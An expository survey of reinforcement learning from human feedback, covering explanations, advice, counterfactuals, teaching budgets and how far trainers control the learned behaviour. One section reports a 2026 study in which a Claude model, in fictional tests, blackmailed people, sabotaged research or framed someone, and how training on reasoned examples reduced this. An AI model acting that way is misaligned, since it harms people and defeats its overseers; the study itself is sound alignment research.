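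The same marks were much less useful in other methods. Attention-Align, which Guan and colleagues adapted from work on image classification, mapped the parts of the image that the agent's network relied on and penalised any difference between this map and the trainer's boxes. It did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is already unstable. Another method trained a separate network to predict the boxes and hide the rest of the image. It helped only in Pong and worsened performance in the more complex games, perhaps because its predictions were wrong for unfamiliar images. Blurring or cropping the images without regard to the boxes did not help either, so EXPAND's advantage did not come simply from having more images.

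The failure of Attention-Align does not mean that a designer should never train a network's attention directly. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, did so successfully for policies that copy demonstrations. Their penalty is

λ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ψ²‖

where m rates the importance of each point in the image from 0 to 1, ψ is the network's activity at that point, ⊙ multiplies the two point by point, and λ sets the strength. The penalty discourages activity in unimportant places but does not demand activity in the important ones, whereas Attention-Align required a match everywhere. A demonstration also gives the policy a fixed action to copy, while the targets in Q-learning shift as the values change. Either difference could explain the better result.

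In AutoFocus-IL, a model that understands images and text chooses the important objects, so people don't have to mark them. In a driving simulator, the method scored 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for ordinary copying. It also scored about two points more than the best method that used recordings of where people looked, though this lead is smaller than the standard error of its scores. On a real robot arm with distracting objects in view, it lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts and pulled a pot in 6 of 10, while ordinary copying lifted the carrot once and never pulled the pot.

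### Thirty minutes with human trainers

To test whether people could explain their verdicts quickly enough, Guan and colleagues had three graduate students train agents in Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. The trainers gave an average of 2,405 verdicts without explanations and 2,026 with them, about 16% fewer. The agents trained with explanations still scored significantly higher.

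These figures amount to at least 68 and 80 verdicts a minute. They probably count frames rather than key presses, because the program applied each response to every frame it had shown 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. Enduro also suited the method, because the software could find the cars and lanes by itself and the objects that matter rarely change within two seconds. The test covered one game and three runs of each method, so it is weak evidence of how long people would need to explain a more varied scene.

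### Reasons in words

A box can show which object mattered but not what was wrong with it. People who explain a task aloud give reasons without being asked. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) found this in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, where five people described how to play a Mario game. The participants talked about objects such as coins and enemies, and none mentioned a distance or a speed. Many also justified their instructions, for example by saying that Mario should jump on an enemy to avoid losing a life.

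The researchers used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative, to divide the sentences into advice on what to do and warnings about what to avoid. The software was trained on film reviews. It correctly treated a sentence about how bad it would be to walk into an enemy as a warning. But it rated "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as negative, although the speaker was recommending a jump. In the free explanations, only 47% of the sentences it rated as negative were warnings.

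Krening and colleagues therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and treated it as advice if at least half the clauses were positive or neutral. The sentence about the shell has a neutral clause followed by a negative one, so it now counts as advice. This raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for free explanations, and from 50% to 86% when the researchers asked for one action per object.

The agent received only advice, as pairs of an object and an action such as "enemy: jump right", and not the reasons behind it. For each position of the object relative to Mario, it followed the advice a set number of times, for example 25, and then relied on its own experience. To combine several pieces of advice, the program temporarily gave a recommended action a value of 2,000 and a forbidden one −2,000. If the advice recommended walking right for a coin but forbade it for an enemy, and both were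 in view, walking right scored 0. Jumping right, which the advice recommended for enemies, scored 2,000.

With the best participant's advice, Mario fell into 16% of chasms after 400 runs, compared with 34% without advice. Deliberately harmful advice had little lasting effect, because the agent soon learned that it led to penalties. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome, because it earned some reward and the agent took longer to find better actions.

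These agents learned from a survey in which participants matched listed objects with listed actions, so the results do not show that an agent could learn the game from free speech. Nobody mentioned chasms in the free explanations, although chasms were the leading cause of death. When the researchers asked for one action per object, people mentioned more objects, but nearly all their advice was to jump. Krening and colleagues thought that fitting answers into a prescribed form had taken up too much of the participants' attention.

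They proposed turning reasons into rewards in later work, so that an agent told about losing a life would treat it as a penalty. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, moved toward this by attaching the sentiment to features of the task instead of to whole sentences. In principle, the remark about the shell could then count against shells without counting against jumping.

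### What would have been better

A trainer can also explain a judgment by giving a counterfactual, a case in which the judgment would have been different. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) added two kinds to TAMER. After the robot goes east from b2, the trainer can name a better action, as in "Bad, but north would have been good", or a state where the same action would have been right, as in "Bad, but east would have been good on b3".

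Either remark gives TAMER two examples instead of one. The prediction for east from b2 moves towards −1, and the prediction for north from b2, or for east from b3, moves towards +1. A third term in the loss pushes the network's internal descriptions of the two cases apart:

max(0, cos(E₁, E₂))

E₁ and E₂ are the vectors that the network's last hidden layer produces for the bad case and the good one. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.6 to the loss, and there is no penalty if the cosine is 0 or less.

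Karalus and Lindner tested this with a simulated teacher on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. Both kinds of counterfactual made learning faster overall, mainly at the beginning, when the agent made many mistakes that the teacher could explain. Alternative actions helped more than alternative states, which did not help consistently across tasks. When a quarter of the feedback was random, alternative actions still helped, but alternative states struggled to match plain TAMER.

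The remark "north would have been good" is a correction. The remark about b3 is closer to an explanation, because comparing b3 with b2 shows what made the move wrong, but this kind of remark was less useful than the correction. Karalus and Lindner suggest this is because the agent already knows how to reach b2 and can go north on its next visit, whereas it may not reach b3 for some time.

The researchers also tested whether any additional correct example would have helped as much. Examples from unrelated situations helped less, but the researchers had switched off the third loss term for them, which may explain part of the difference.

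The experiments measured the agent's steps but did not measure the teacher's effort. A program can look up a state where an action would have been right, but a person has to imagine one and describe it. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh object more generally that tests with simulated feedback focus on learning speed and overlook problems such as frustration.

### Teaching a language model reasons

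Large language models can already follow a written argument before anyone trains them on a particular task. Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, used this to correct a fault in Claude's behaviour and described the work in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with fictional tests in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did such things in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained it further on several sets of written examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

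| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows the model always behaves well, so the fall from 15% to 3% suggests that the reasoning helped. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Training on advice did reduce it, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it.

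Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI systems that act well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Together, the stories and documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of tests, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared in the audits.

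An EXPAND trainer explains a verdict on something the agent has just done, whereas Claude's training examples contained reasons that a language model had written in advance. Claude learned to produce similar text, mostly by imitation. EXPAND was meant to make an agent learn one task faster, while Anthropic wanted good behaviour to carry over to situations that the training did not cover. The closest earlier parallel is the odd-one-out experiment, where several rules fitted the training cases and the explanations determined which one the agent applied later.

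Reasons alone do not explain how far the training carried over. The 85-million-token set also contained reasoning about values, yet training on it gave worse audit results than training on the much smaller set of advice. The two sets differed in their situations as well as their arguments, and Kutasov and colleagues stress that varied training examples matter too. Results also depended on the quality of the answers. A model had rewritten each answer in the advice examples to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour in the tests rose from about 1% to 19%.

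## Sample efficiency: what was saved and who paid for it

Researchers usually judge a teaching method by how much faster the agent learns with it. But an agent that learns from a person uses up at least four budgets:

- the steps the agent takes in its environment
- the signals the person gives
- the minutes the person spends, including time spent only watching
- the designer's work on features, languages and interfaces

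Suppose a designer compares three ways of training the robot to reach its charger, with these invented results:

| Method | Robot's steps | Teacher's signals | Teacher's time | Designer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| "Good" and "Bad" | 400 | 300 | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| One written rule | 600 | 1 | 2 minutes | 40 hours |

Verdicts cut the number of training steps by 80%. But each step takes three seconds when the robot has to wait for a verdict and one second when it doesn't, so training time falls only from 33 minutes to 20, and the teacher has to be there throughout. Training with the rule takes more steps than training with verdicts but much less of the teacher's time. Designing a language for rules takes 36 hours longer than designing two buttons. The rule saves 18 minutes of teaching per floor, so it takes 120 floors to make up for the extra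 design time.

Published savings usually cover only some of these budgets. EXPAND, for example, reported savings in steps and verdicts rather than minutes. An operator who corrects a robot may have to control it for a third of its training. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) cites a method that used three minutes of human guidance to save seven hours of learning in simulated soccer. That comparison leaves out the designer's work, and nobody had to watch the program for those seven hours.

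*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learned from people. Eight counted the signals people gave, and five measured mental workload. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) fixes the number of ratings per person, separately reports the length of the whole session (about an hour), and includes a workload questionnaire.

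### Combining praise with the task's reward

Saving steps early in training also doesn't guarantee a better final agent. TAMER's Tetris agents, for instance, learned quickly but levelled off far below the best programs.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both benefits in Mountain Car by adding the task's reward, which TAMER ignores. They took the predictions of praise, Ĥ(s, a), that two TAMER agents had learned from their trainers. One was typical of a group of 19 trainers and the other was the best of them. They kept these predictions fixed while a new agent learned from the task's reward with Sarsa, the relative of Q-learning they had used before. The reward was −1 per step, so faster trips scored higher.

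They tested eight ways for the new agent to use Ĥ:

| Use of Ĥ | Did its weight fade? | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to Q(s, a) when choosing an action | Yes | Best with both trainers |
| Let Ĥ choose the action some of the time | Yes | Second best |
| Add it to the reward | Yes | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Add it to Q(s, a) for choosing and for learning | No | Better than Sarsa alone |
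| Start Q(s, a) at a multiple of Ĥ | No | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Use its highest value in each state as a shaping potential | No | Little effect |
| Add an extra action, "do what Ĥ prefers" | No | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Give it to the learner as an extra input | No | Worse than Sarsa alone |

The first four methods also performed better at the end of training than Sarsa alone. To check whether Sarsa just needed more time, Knox and Stone gave it 1,000 episodes. Almost all the combinations that were ahead after 500 episodes were still ahead, so the trainers' feedback had improved the final result as well as the speed. However, the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers reported each method's results at the setting that earned it the most reward.

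The shaping potential may have failed because it used Ĥ to compare states. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state and contains little information about which states are better.

The feedback also helped less when every Q-value started at 0, which is too high in a task where each step earns a reward of −1. When the agent tried the action the trainer preferred, that action's value fell, so the untried actions, still at 0, looked better. Starting at −120, roughly the score of a good trip, avoided this. Without feedback, Sarsa did better with the high starting values, so a designer who adds a trainer may have to retune the learner.

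### Why the trainer's influence has to fade

The best method in the table, called action biasing, chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a)

Suppose the agent has learned the correct values of two actions, −100 and −105, but the trainer preferred the worse one, so Ĥ is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With w = 10, the totals are −99 and −96, and the agent chooses the worse action. More experience can't fix this, because Q is already correct. Unlike the advice unit in keepaway, action biasing keeps Ĥ out of the learning, so only a smaller w can remove the mistake, in this case one below 6.25. Knox and Stone multiplied w by 0.98 after every episode, so it would take 24 episodes to fall that far.

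A fixed schedule works if the trainer has already left. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (2011), Knox, Setapen and Stone let the trainer step in at any time, so the influence had to rise as well as fall. For each feature of the task, the program kept a trace e between 0 and 1, which rose when the trainer gave feedback in a state with that feature and then slowly faded. The weight in the current state was

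w = c (e · f) / Σ fᵢ

where f lists how strongly each feature is present and c is the largest weight allowed. If two features have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and traces of 0.8 and 0.2, w is c × (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.6c. The trainer therefore had the most influence in situations like those they had recently judged. Without further feedback, the weight fell to about a tenth in 100 episodes.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They gave feedback for only ten of the 500 episodes, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60. With action biasing, the agents did better than Sarsa alone at all three starting times, both in total and over the last 100 episodes. Some of the feedback produced predictions that, used alone, would have left the car driving back and forth forever from certain starting points. Agents that combined these flawed predictions with the task's reward did about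 as well as the others.

Adding the predicted praise to the reward also helped at first. But performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about 100 episodes to recover. Sarsa had kept passing the predicted praise back from later steps to earlier ones, as it does with any reward. Knox and colleagues conclude that a learner should not look as far ahead for praise as it does for the task's reward. Action biasing is the extreme case, with a discount factor of 0 for praise.

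### Choosing when to help

A teacher with few messages to give can also choose when to give them. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program teach another program by naming the best action in the current state. The teacher could do this only n times and followed one of four rules:

- Early advising: help in the first n states.
- Importance advising: help only in states where the choice of action matters.
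- Mistake correcting: have the student announce its next action, and help only if the choice matters and the student is wrong.
- Predictive advising: do the same, but predict the student's action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst action values, according to the teacher:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

On the robot's floor, the best possible values on b2 range from 0.81 for north to 0 for east, so the importance is 0.81. On a1, the best moves are worth 0.656 and bumping into a wall is worth 0.590, so the importance is 0.066, and a teacher who can send only one message should save it for b2.

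In Pac-Man, the teacher could send 1,000 messages, about half the number of steps in one good game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. For students that represented the game with seven carefully designed features, using all the messages at the start made no significant difference. Saving them for important states helped, and saving them for mistakes in those states helped more. This last method worked better when the student announced its moves than when the teacher had to predict the student's mistakes.

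Students that used 16 simpler features benefited from all four rules, and predictive advising worked as well as mistake correcting. But these students could reach only about 2,600 points, compared with 3,800 for those that used the seven designed features. Torrey and Taylor did not expect teaching to raise these limits, so the teacher's advice could not replace the designer's work in improving final performance.

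In Mountain Car, where the teacher had 100 messages, importance advising and mistake correcting usually had small advantages. The teacher predicted the student's action correctly only 44% to 59% of the time, and predictive advising did no better than early advising in three of the four comparisons. In both tasks, Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds and reported the best one for each pair of teacher and student. Early advising had no threshold to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours the other rules.

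The budget in these experiments limited how many messages the teacher could send, but not how many moves it had to check. For the students with seven features, mistake correcting worked best when the teacher spread its 1,000 messages over 100 games of up to 2,000 steps each. A person in the teacher's place might have to check up to 200,000 moves to send those messages.

The learner can take over some of this work by asking for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) proposes SPARQ, a method in which a robot asks for help when its performance gets worse or stops improving. The robot waits after each question and stops asking when its question budget runs out. In a simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up a cube with a program as its teacher. It succeeded 61% of the time without help and every time with SPARQ.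 SPARQ used 13.2% of the question budget, compared with 26.6% for a robot that asked whenever it could.

A robot that asked at random did just as well with 12.6% of the budget. The saving therefore came from asking less often, and there is no evidence that SPARQ chose better moments. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. In Pac-Man, most moves hardly mattered but a few could lose the game, so timing had more effect.

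### Simulated teachers and people

Simulated teachers make these comparisons easy to run, but unlike people, they do not get tired, respond late or leave. Taylor and colleagues, who used simulated teachers, wrote that it was unclear how far the results would apply to people.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated a teacher with some human weaknesses. It could say only "good" or "bad", missed some actions, and in some tests stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. In tests with delayed feedback, 60% of its verdicts arrived one step after the action and 10% arrived two steps after it. A learner that assigned each verdict to the latest action would assign 70% of them to the wrong action.

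The researchers compared four learners on a small maze and a taxi game. In the maze, adding the verdicts to the reward improved on deep Q-learning alone, but only when there were no delays. Deep TAMER, which used only the verdicts, did particularly badly when verdicts were rare and stopped improving once they ended.

DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning version of action biasing, did best. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of Q and Ĥ, and halves the weight on Ĥ about every 6,900 steps. It also spreads each piece of feedback over the last three steps, which helped even though the assumed delays did not match the real ones. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned a maze from a person's facial expressions, although the software misread about 15% of them.

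The simulated teacher still followed a fixed rule, judging whether the agent had moved closer to its goal. Bignold and colleagues measured what real people provide by asking 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help an agent in Mountain Car. Ten judged its last action and ten recommended its next one, left or right. Everyone first heard how to solve the task and then had half a second per step to respond.

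People who recommended actions responded on more than twice as many steps as those who gave verdicts. They also responded on almost twice the share of available steps, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues called it significant only because they had set an unusually loose threshold of 0.1146.

The difference in accuracy was much clearer, with recommendations almost twice as accurate as verdicts. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the verdicts can't have been right much more than half the time, about what guessing would achieve. When there are only two actions, a recommendation carries no more bits than a verdict, so its advantage here came from people making fewer errors.

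Bignold and colleagues suspect that many of the errors came from late advice. In Mountain Car the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so a late "left" is probably still correct, but an untrained agent keeps changing its action, so a late "good" may refer to the wrong one. This explanation fits the finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the track, where the best action changes. The gap might be smaller in a slower task, or with a program that allows for delay. Recommending actions would also be harder for people who had not just heard the solution.

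Collecting more feedback does not always yield more information. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality beside a moving robot and say whether it kept enough distance. Participants prompted after every third crate gave an average of 9.2 responses, while those who could respond whenever they liked gave 5.2. There was no clear difference in mental workload between the groups. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted responses corresponded better to how safe people said they had felt. The robot did not learn from either kind of response, so the effect on training is unknown.

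### Live feedback from fifty people

Most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm. The participants rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale, instead of pressing buttons. The program added each rating to the task's reward. It also trained a network to imitate the person's ratings, and this network took over the rating when the person stopped after ten minutes.

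The agents played a version of Bowling, searched a maze for treasure, and chased an opponent in hide-and-seek. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without a person, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. In Bowling it had only a slight advantage. If the algorithm alone needed the full 20 minutes of the experiment, GUIDE saved ten minutes of computer time but used ten minutes of a person's attention. That trade is worthwhile only if experience is hard to collect or the better final result matters.

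GUIDE adds feedback to the reward, as did the agents that collapsed in Mountain Car. It may have worked partly because each step in the maze games subtracted 1 point and a rating could add at most 1. An agent could not gain points overall by wandering around to collect positive ratings.

Participants who scored higher on six short tests taken before the experiment, which covered skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes, tended to train better agents. The strength of this link is unclear, because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522 and a correlation can't be greater than 1. The designers also had to set the assumed delay in people's ratings by hand for each game, at two seconds for Bowling and one for the maze games.

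*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used the same recordings to improve the agent's training after the person left. It found that people gave very different ratings to similar behaviour at different times, perhaps because they expected more as the agent improved. A network that imitates the raw ratings has to fit these contradictions.

Pref-GUIDE therefore compares only ratings from the same five seconds. Ten ratings in that time give 45 pairs, and in each pair the program prefers the behaviour with the higher rating. Differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings of 0.60 and 0.55 are a tie, but both beat −0.10. The program then trains a reward r so that the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

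P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The agents trained with this reward for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. For the 15 people with the highest test scores, the new reward worked better than GUIDE's in all three games. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt, so comparing ratings did not make up for poor feedback.

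Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward for each person and took a vote among the 50 rewards on every pair. The reward they trained on these votes gave the best results in every game, and in the two maze games it beat a reward designed by experts. A single reward trained on everyone's comparisons, without the vote, did worse in the maze games, although it used the same human input.

This success required ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours in total for each maze game. Ji and Chen used the result to train 50 agents, which averages ten minutes of feedback per agent, but training only one agent would still require all 50 people.

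## Controllability: whether teachers got the behaviour they wanted

Savings in learning time usually refer to a score that a designer chose in advance, but a teacher may want behaviour that the score does not describe. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Teaching agents with human feedback*, treat this as a separate benefit of human teaching: besides speeding up learning, it lets users decide what counts as correct. Whether it really does so depends on three questions:

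- Can the teacher produce the behaviour they intend?
- Can they change it later without damaging the rest?
- Can they foresee what a message will do?

A high task score is not enough to answer any of these questions. Suppose people often step out of the stairwell onto b2, so the teacher wants the robot to keep off that square. Four safe five-move routes lead from a1 to the charger, each worth 0.656, but two of them cross b2, so a robot with a perfect score may still cross b2 on every run. The score also doesn't show whether teaching the robot another route would worsen its behaviour from c1, or whether the teacher could have predicted which route it would choose.

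The behaviour a teacher wants may not earn the highest score. In Radiation World, a game that Krening and Feigh used, an agent has to rescue an injured person after a radiation leak. The shortest route runs next to the radiation, takes 10 steps and earns 102 points. A route that avoids the radiation takes 12 steps and earns 100. A teacher who worries about radiation wants the second route, but a learner that maximises the score will eventually take the first.

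### Five behaviours from two buttons

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes how Knox, the only trainer, taught one robot several behaviours without any coded reward. He pressed one button for +1 and another for −1. The robot, Nexi, moved on wheels and could turn left or right, move forward or stay still. Its learner, a version of TAMER, received only the distance and direction of a movable object, which a motion-capture system tracked.

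| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front; otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
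| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if the object repelled it; otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The algorithm was the same each time, so the differences in behaviour came from Knox's feedback and from where Knox moved the object. Cobot had also learned different behaviour for different users, but Nexi's trainer set out to teach five particular behaviours and succeeded with all of them.

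Some earlier sessions failed, nearly always because the trainer and the program had different information about what was happening. Most often, the object had left the cameras' range and the program kept using its last known position. Knox judged the robot's response to the object's real position, but the program recorded the feedback as if the object were still in its old position. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

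Timing caused other failures. When the robot switched actions, it took a moment to start moving visibly, so feedback could count towards the wrong action. The researchers made each action last long enough for a trainer to judge it, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others. After they added the alarm, Knox taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions. By then Knox also had another half day of practice and a better teaching strategy, so the alarm may not explain all the improvement.

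Knox taught each behaviour separately, so the study does not show whether a trainer could change one later, but the learner's design would make small changes fairly easy. It predicted the verdict on an action by averaging past verdicts on that action from the k most similar situations, where k was the square root of the number of verdicts on the action, rounded down. Suppose the trainer has given moving forward 16 verdicts of "Good" at various distances, and now wants the robot to stop one metre from the object. The prediction there is an average of four verdicts, so three verdicts of "Bad" at one metre would make it negative. At three metres the nearest verdicts are still "Good", so the robot keeps approaching.

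Other versions of TAMER were harder to change safely. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, one version lost part of what it had learned earlier while learning something new. Mild praise could also make it abandon the behaviour the trainer was praising, which few teachers would expect.

Later work let people adjust a trained robot while it was running. In a study by Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024), 23 people changed the style of a painting while a robot traced a shape by itself. They liked the level of control, which was comparable to that of shared autonomy, where a person and a program steer together.

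### A push the robot cannot explain

All five of Nexi's behaviours depended only on the object's position, which the program could represent. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied corrections about something the program has no feature for. They started from the earlier rule for learning from pushes, which raises a feature's weight in the cost function if the push reduces that feature and lowers the weight if the push increases it.

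Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee at an angle. The program's only feature is the cup's distance from the table, with a weight of 0, so height doesn't affect its choice of path. A person twists the arm's hand to level the cup and presses it down slightly in the process, which lowers the distance from 0.8 to 0.6. With a step size α of 0.5, the weight rises from 0 to 0.1, so the program now favours paths closer to the table. The cup is still tilted on the next trip, so the person pushes again. After five such pushes the weight is 0.5, and the arm has learned to carry the cup low but still tilts it.

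Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check how much of the push the known features can explain. The program works out u*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, λ is a constant that weights the penalty on effort, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared forces. Suppose there are two dimensions, λ is 1, and the person applies 6 units of twist and 2 units of downward force. The 2 units of downward force alone would have lowered the cup just as much. The sum of squared forces is 40 for the actual push and 4 for the downward force alone, a difference of 36, so β is about 0.03. A person who wanted the cup lower might instead press down with 2 units and sideways with 0.5, which would make the difference 0.25 and β 4. A low β means most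 of the effort went into something the features do not describe.

The program turns β into a probability p that the known features explain the push. To calibrate it, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. The new rule multiplies each change in the weights by p. If Φ(ξ) and Φ(ξ′) are the features of the path before and after the push, the weights θ change as follows:

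θ ← θ − αp[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)]

If p is 0.05 for the twist, each push raises the weight by 0.005 instead of 0.1. A downward push with a p of 0.95 raises the weight by 0.095, so a real request to lower the cup has almost its full effect.

In a user study, 12 other people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The discounted rule left the arm's behaviour significantly closer to the target than the ordinary rule did when the program lacked the relevant feature. The results did not differ significantly when the program had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the discounted rule.

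But they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Discounting the correction protects the rest of the robot's behaviour but leaves the cup tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could also stop and ask for clarification when none of its features explains a correction.

The check can also fail if a known feature happens to fit the demonstrations. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the program had no feature for. Some of their paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that this was their aim. More varied demonstrations lowered its confidence. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem is worse for models that can represent more goals, because almost any single message may fit some wrong goal.

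### What made teachers feel in control

Krening and Feigh asked 24 people who were not machine-learning experts to train two agents in Radiation World. One agent learned through policy shaping from spoken criticism, such as "Good job" or "That is a bad idea", which sentiment analysis sorted into positive and negative. The other used Newtonian Action Advice. When the person said "up", "down", "left" or "right", the agent immediately moved that way and continued for a set number of steps. It stored the advice for the squares it crossed and followed it again on later visits, unless the person gave new advice there.

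Participants found the advice agent less frustrating, clearer, quicker to respond, more intelligent and better at doing the task as they intended than the criticism agent. It also earned more reward after less training time, with about as many messages. Feigh and Krening (2018) quote participants' reasons in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*. One felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving criticism and could not keep the agent out of the radiation. Another did not understand how the agent would use the criticism.

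The two agents differed in how they treated messages as well as in which messages they accepted. The advice agent always obeyed, while policy shaping treated each verdict as evidence and might still choose another action. A second study kept the messages the same. Another 24 people used the same four words to train four versions of a Q-learner:

- One followed each instruction for a single step.
- One followed it for five steps.
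- One decided by chance whether to follow it during the next five steps.
- One waited two seconds and then followed it for five steps.

People liked the second version best. They found the delayed version the most frustrating and rated it worst for clarity and intelligence. The second version earned more reward than the random and delayed ones, in less time and with fewer messages. People therefore had more or less control with the same words, depending on how the agent responded.

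In these studies, people could see the whole map and usually knew the best route. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the work to games where part of the map is hidden, and hypothesises that the findings will not hold there. A quick, obedient agent may be less satisfying if the teacher does not know where to send it.

### Whether teachers can tell that feedback helped

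A teacher who feels in control may still have made the agent worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people notice when this happens. In the study, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and, where they disagreed with it, named actions they thought were better. The program then chose the policy that agreed with most of their corrections from a small, ready-made set.

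Updating the agent to match people's corrections could make it worse, because the new policy might behave differently elsewhere. In one group, which received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards.

The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. When an update lowered the average score, people who saw the board they had corrected rejected it 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time.

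Participants nevertheless rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. It did so only for that board, where people who saw it recognised 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

The more useful comparison relied on information that a real system may not have. To find the board with the largest difference, the program scored both policies by the standard that participants were supposed to apply. A designer who already had such a score could use it to reject harmful updates without asking anyone. If the teacher's preferences are unknown, the program would need another way to find revealing cases, such as looking for situations where the policies choose different actions.

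### Does a richer message give more control?

A correction on b2 rules out three of the robot's four moves, while "Bad" rules out only one. But a richer message gives the teacher more control only if the learner interprets it as the teacher meant it, can represent its content, and retains that content through later training. Rich messages are not always necessary, since Nexi's trainer managed with two buttons, though the robot had only two inputs and four actions.

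Sophie's Kitchen shows that a learner can misinterpret its teacher's messages. When a teacher clicked on the bowl and gave a reward to mean "use the bowl next", the Q-learner treated this as praise for its previous action, even though the click added information that a reward alone lacks. The best solution is to show teachers how the program has interpreted them and let them correct it. Kim, He and colleagues did this in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), with 20 non-programmers who taught soccer tactics in mixed reality.

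The participants acted out a tactic and explained it aloud, and a vision-language model turned the recording into a program of actions and conditions. In one example, a player lures a defender to the side and receives the ball, then passes to a free teammate if the defender follows, or shoots if the defender goes after the teammate. The system showed the program as a diagram and acted it out, so participants could see misunderstandings, and they refined the program until it matched their intentions. However, programs could use only the basic actions the designers had supplied, such as moving and passing, so participants would not be able to teach a tactic that needed any other action.

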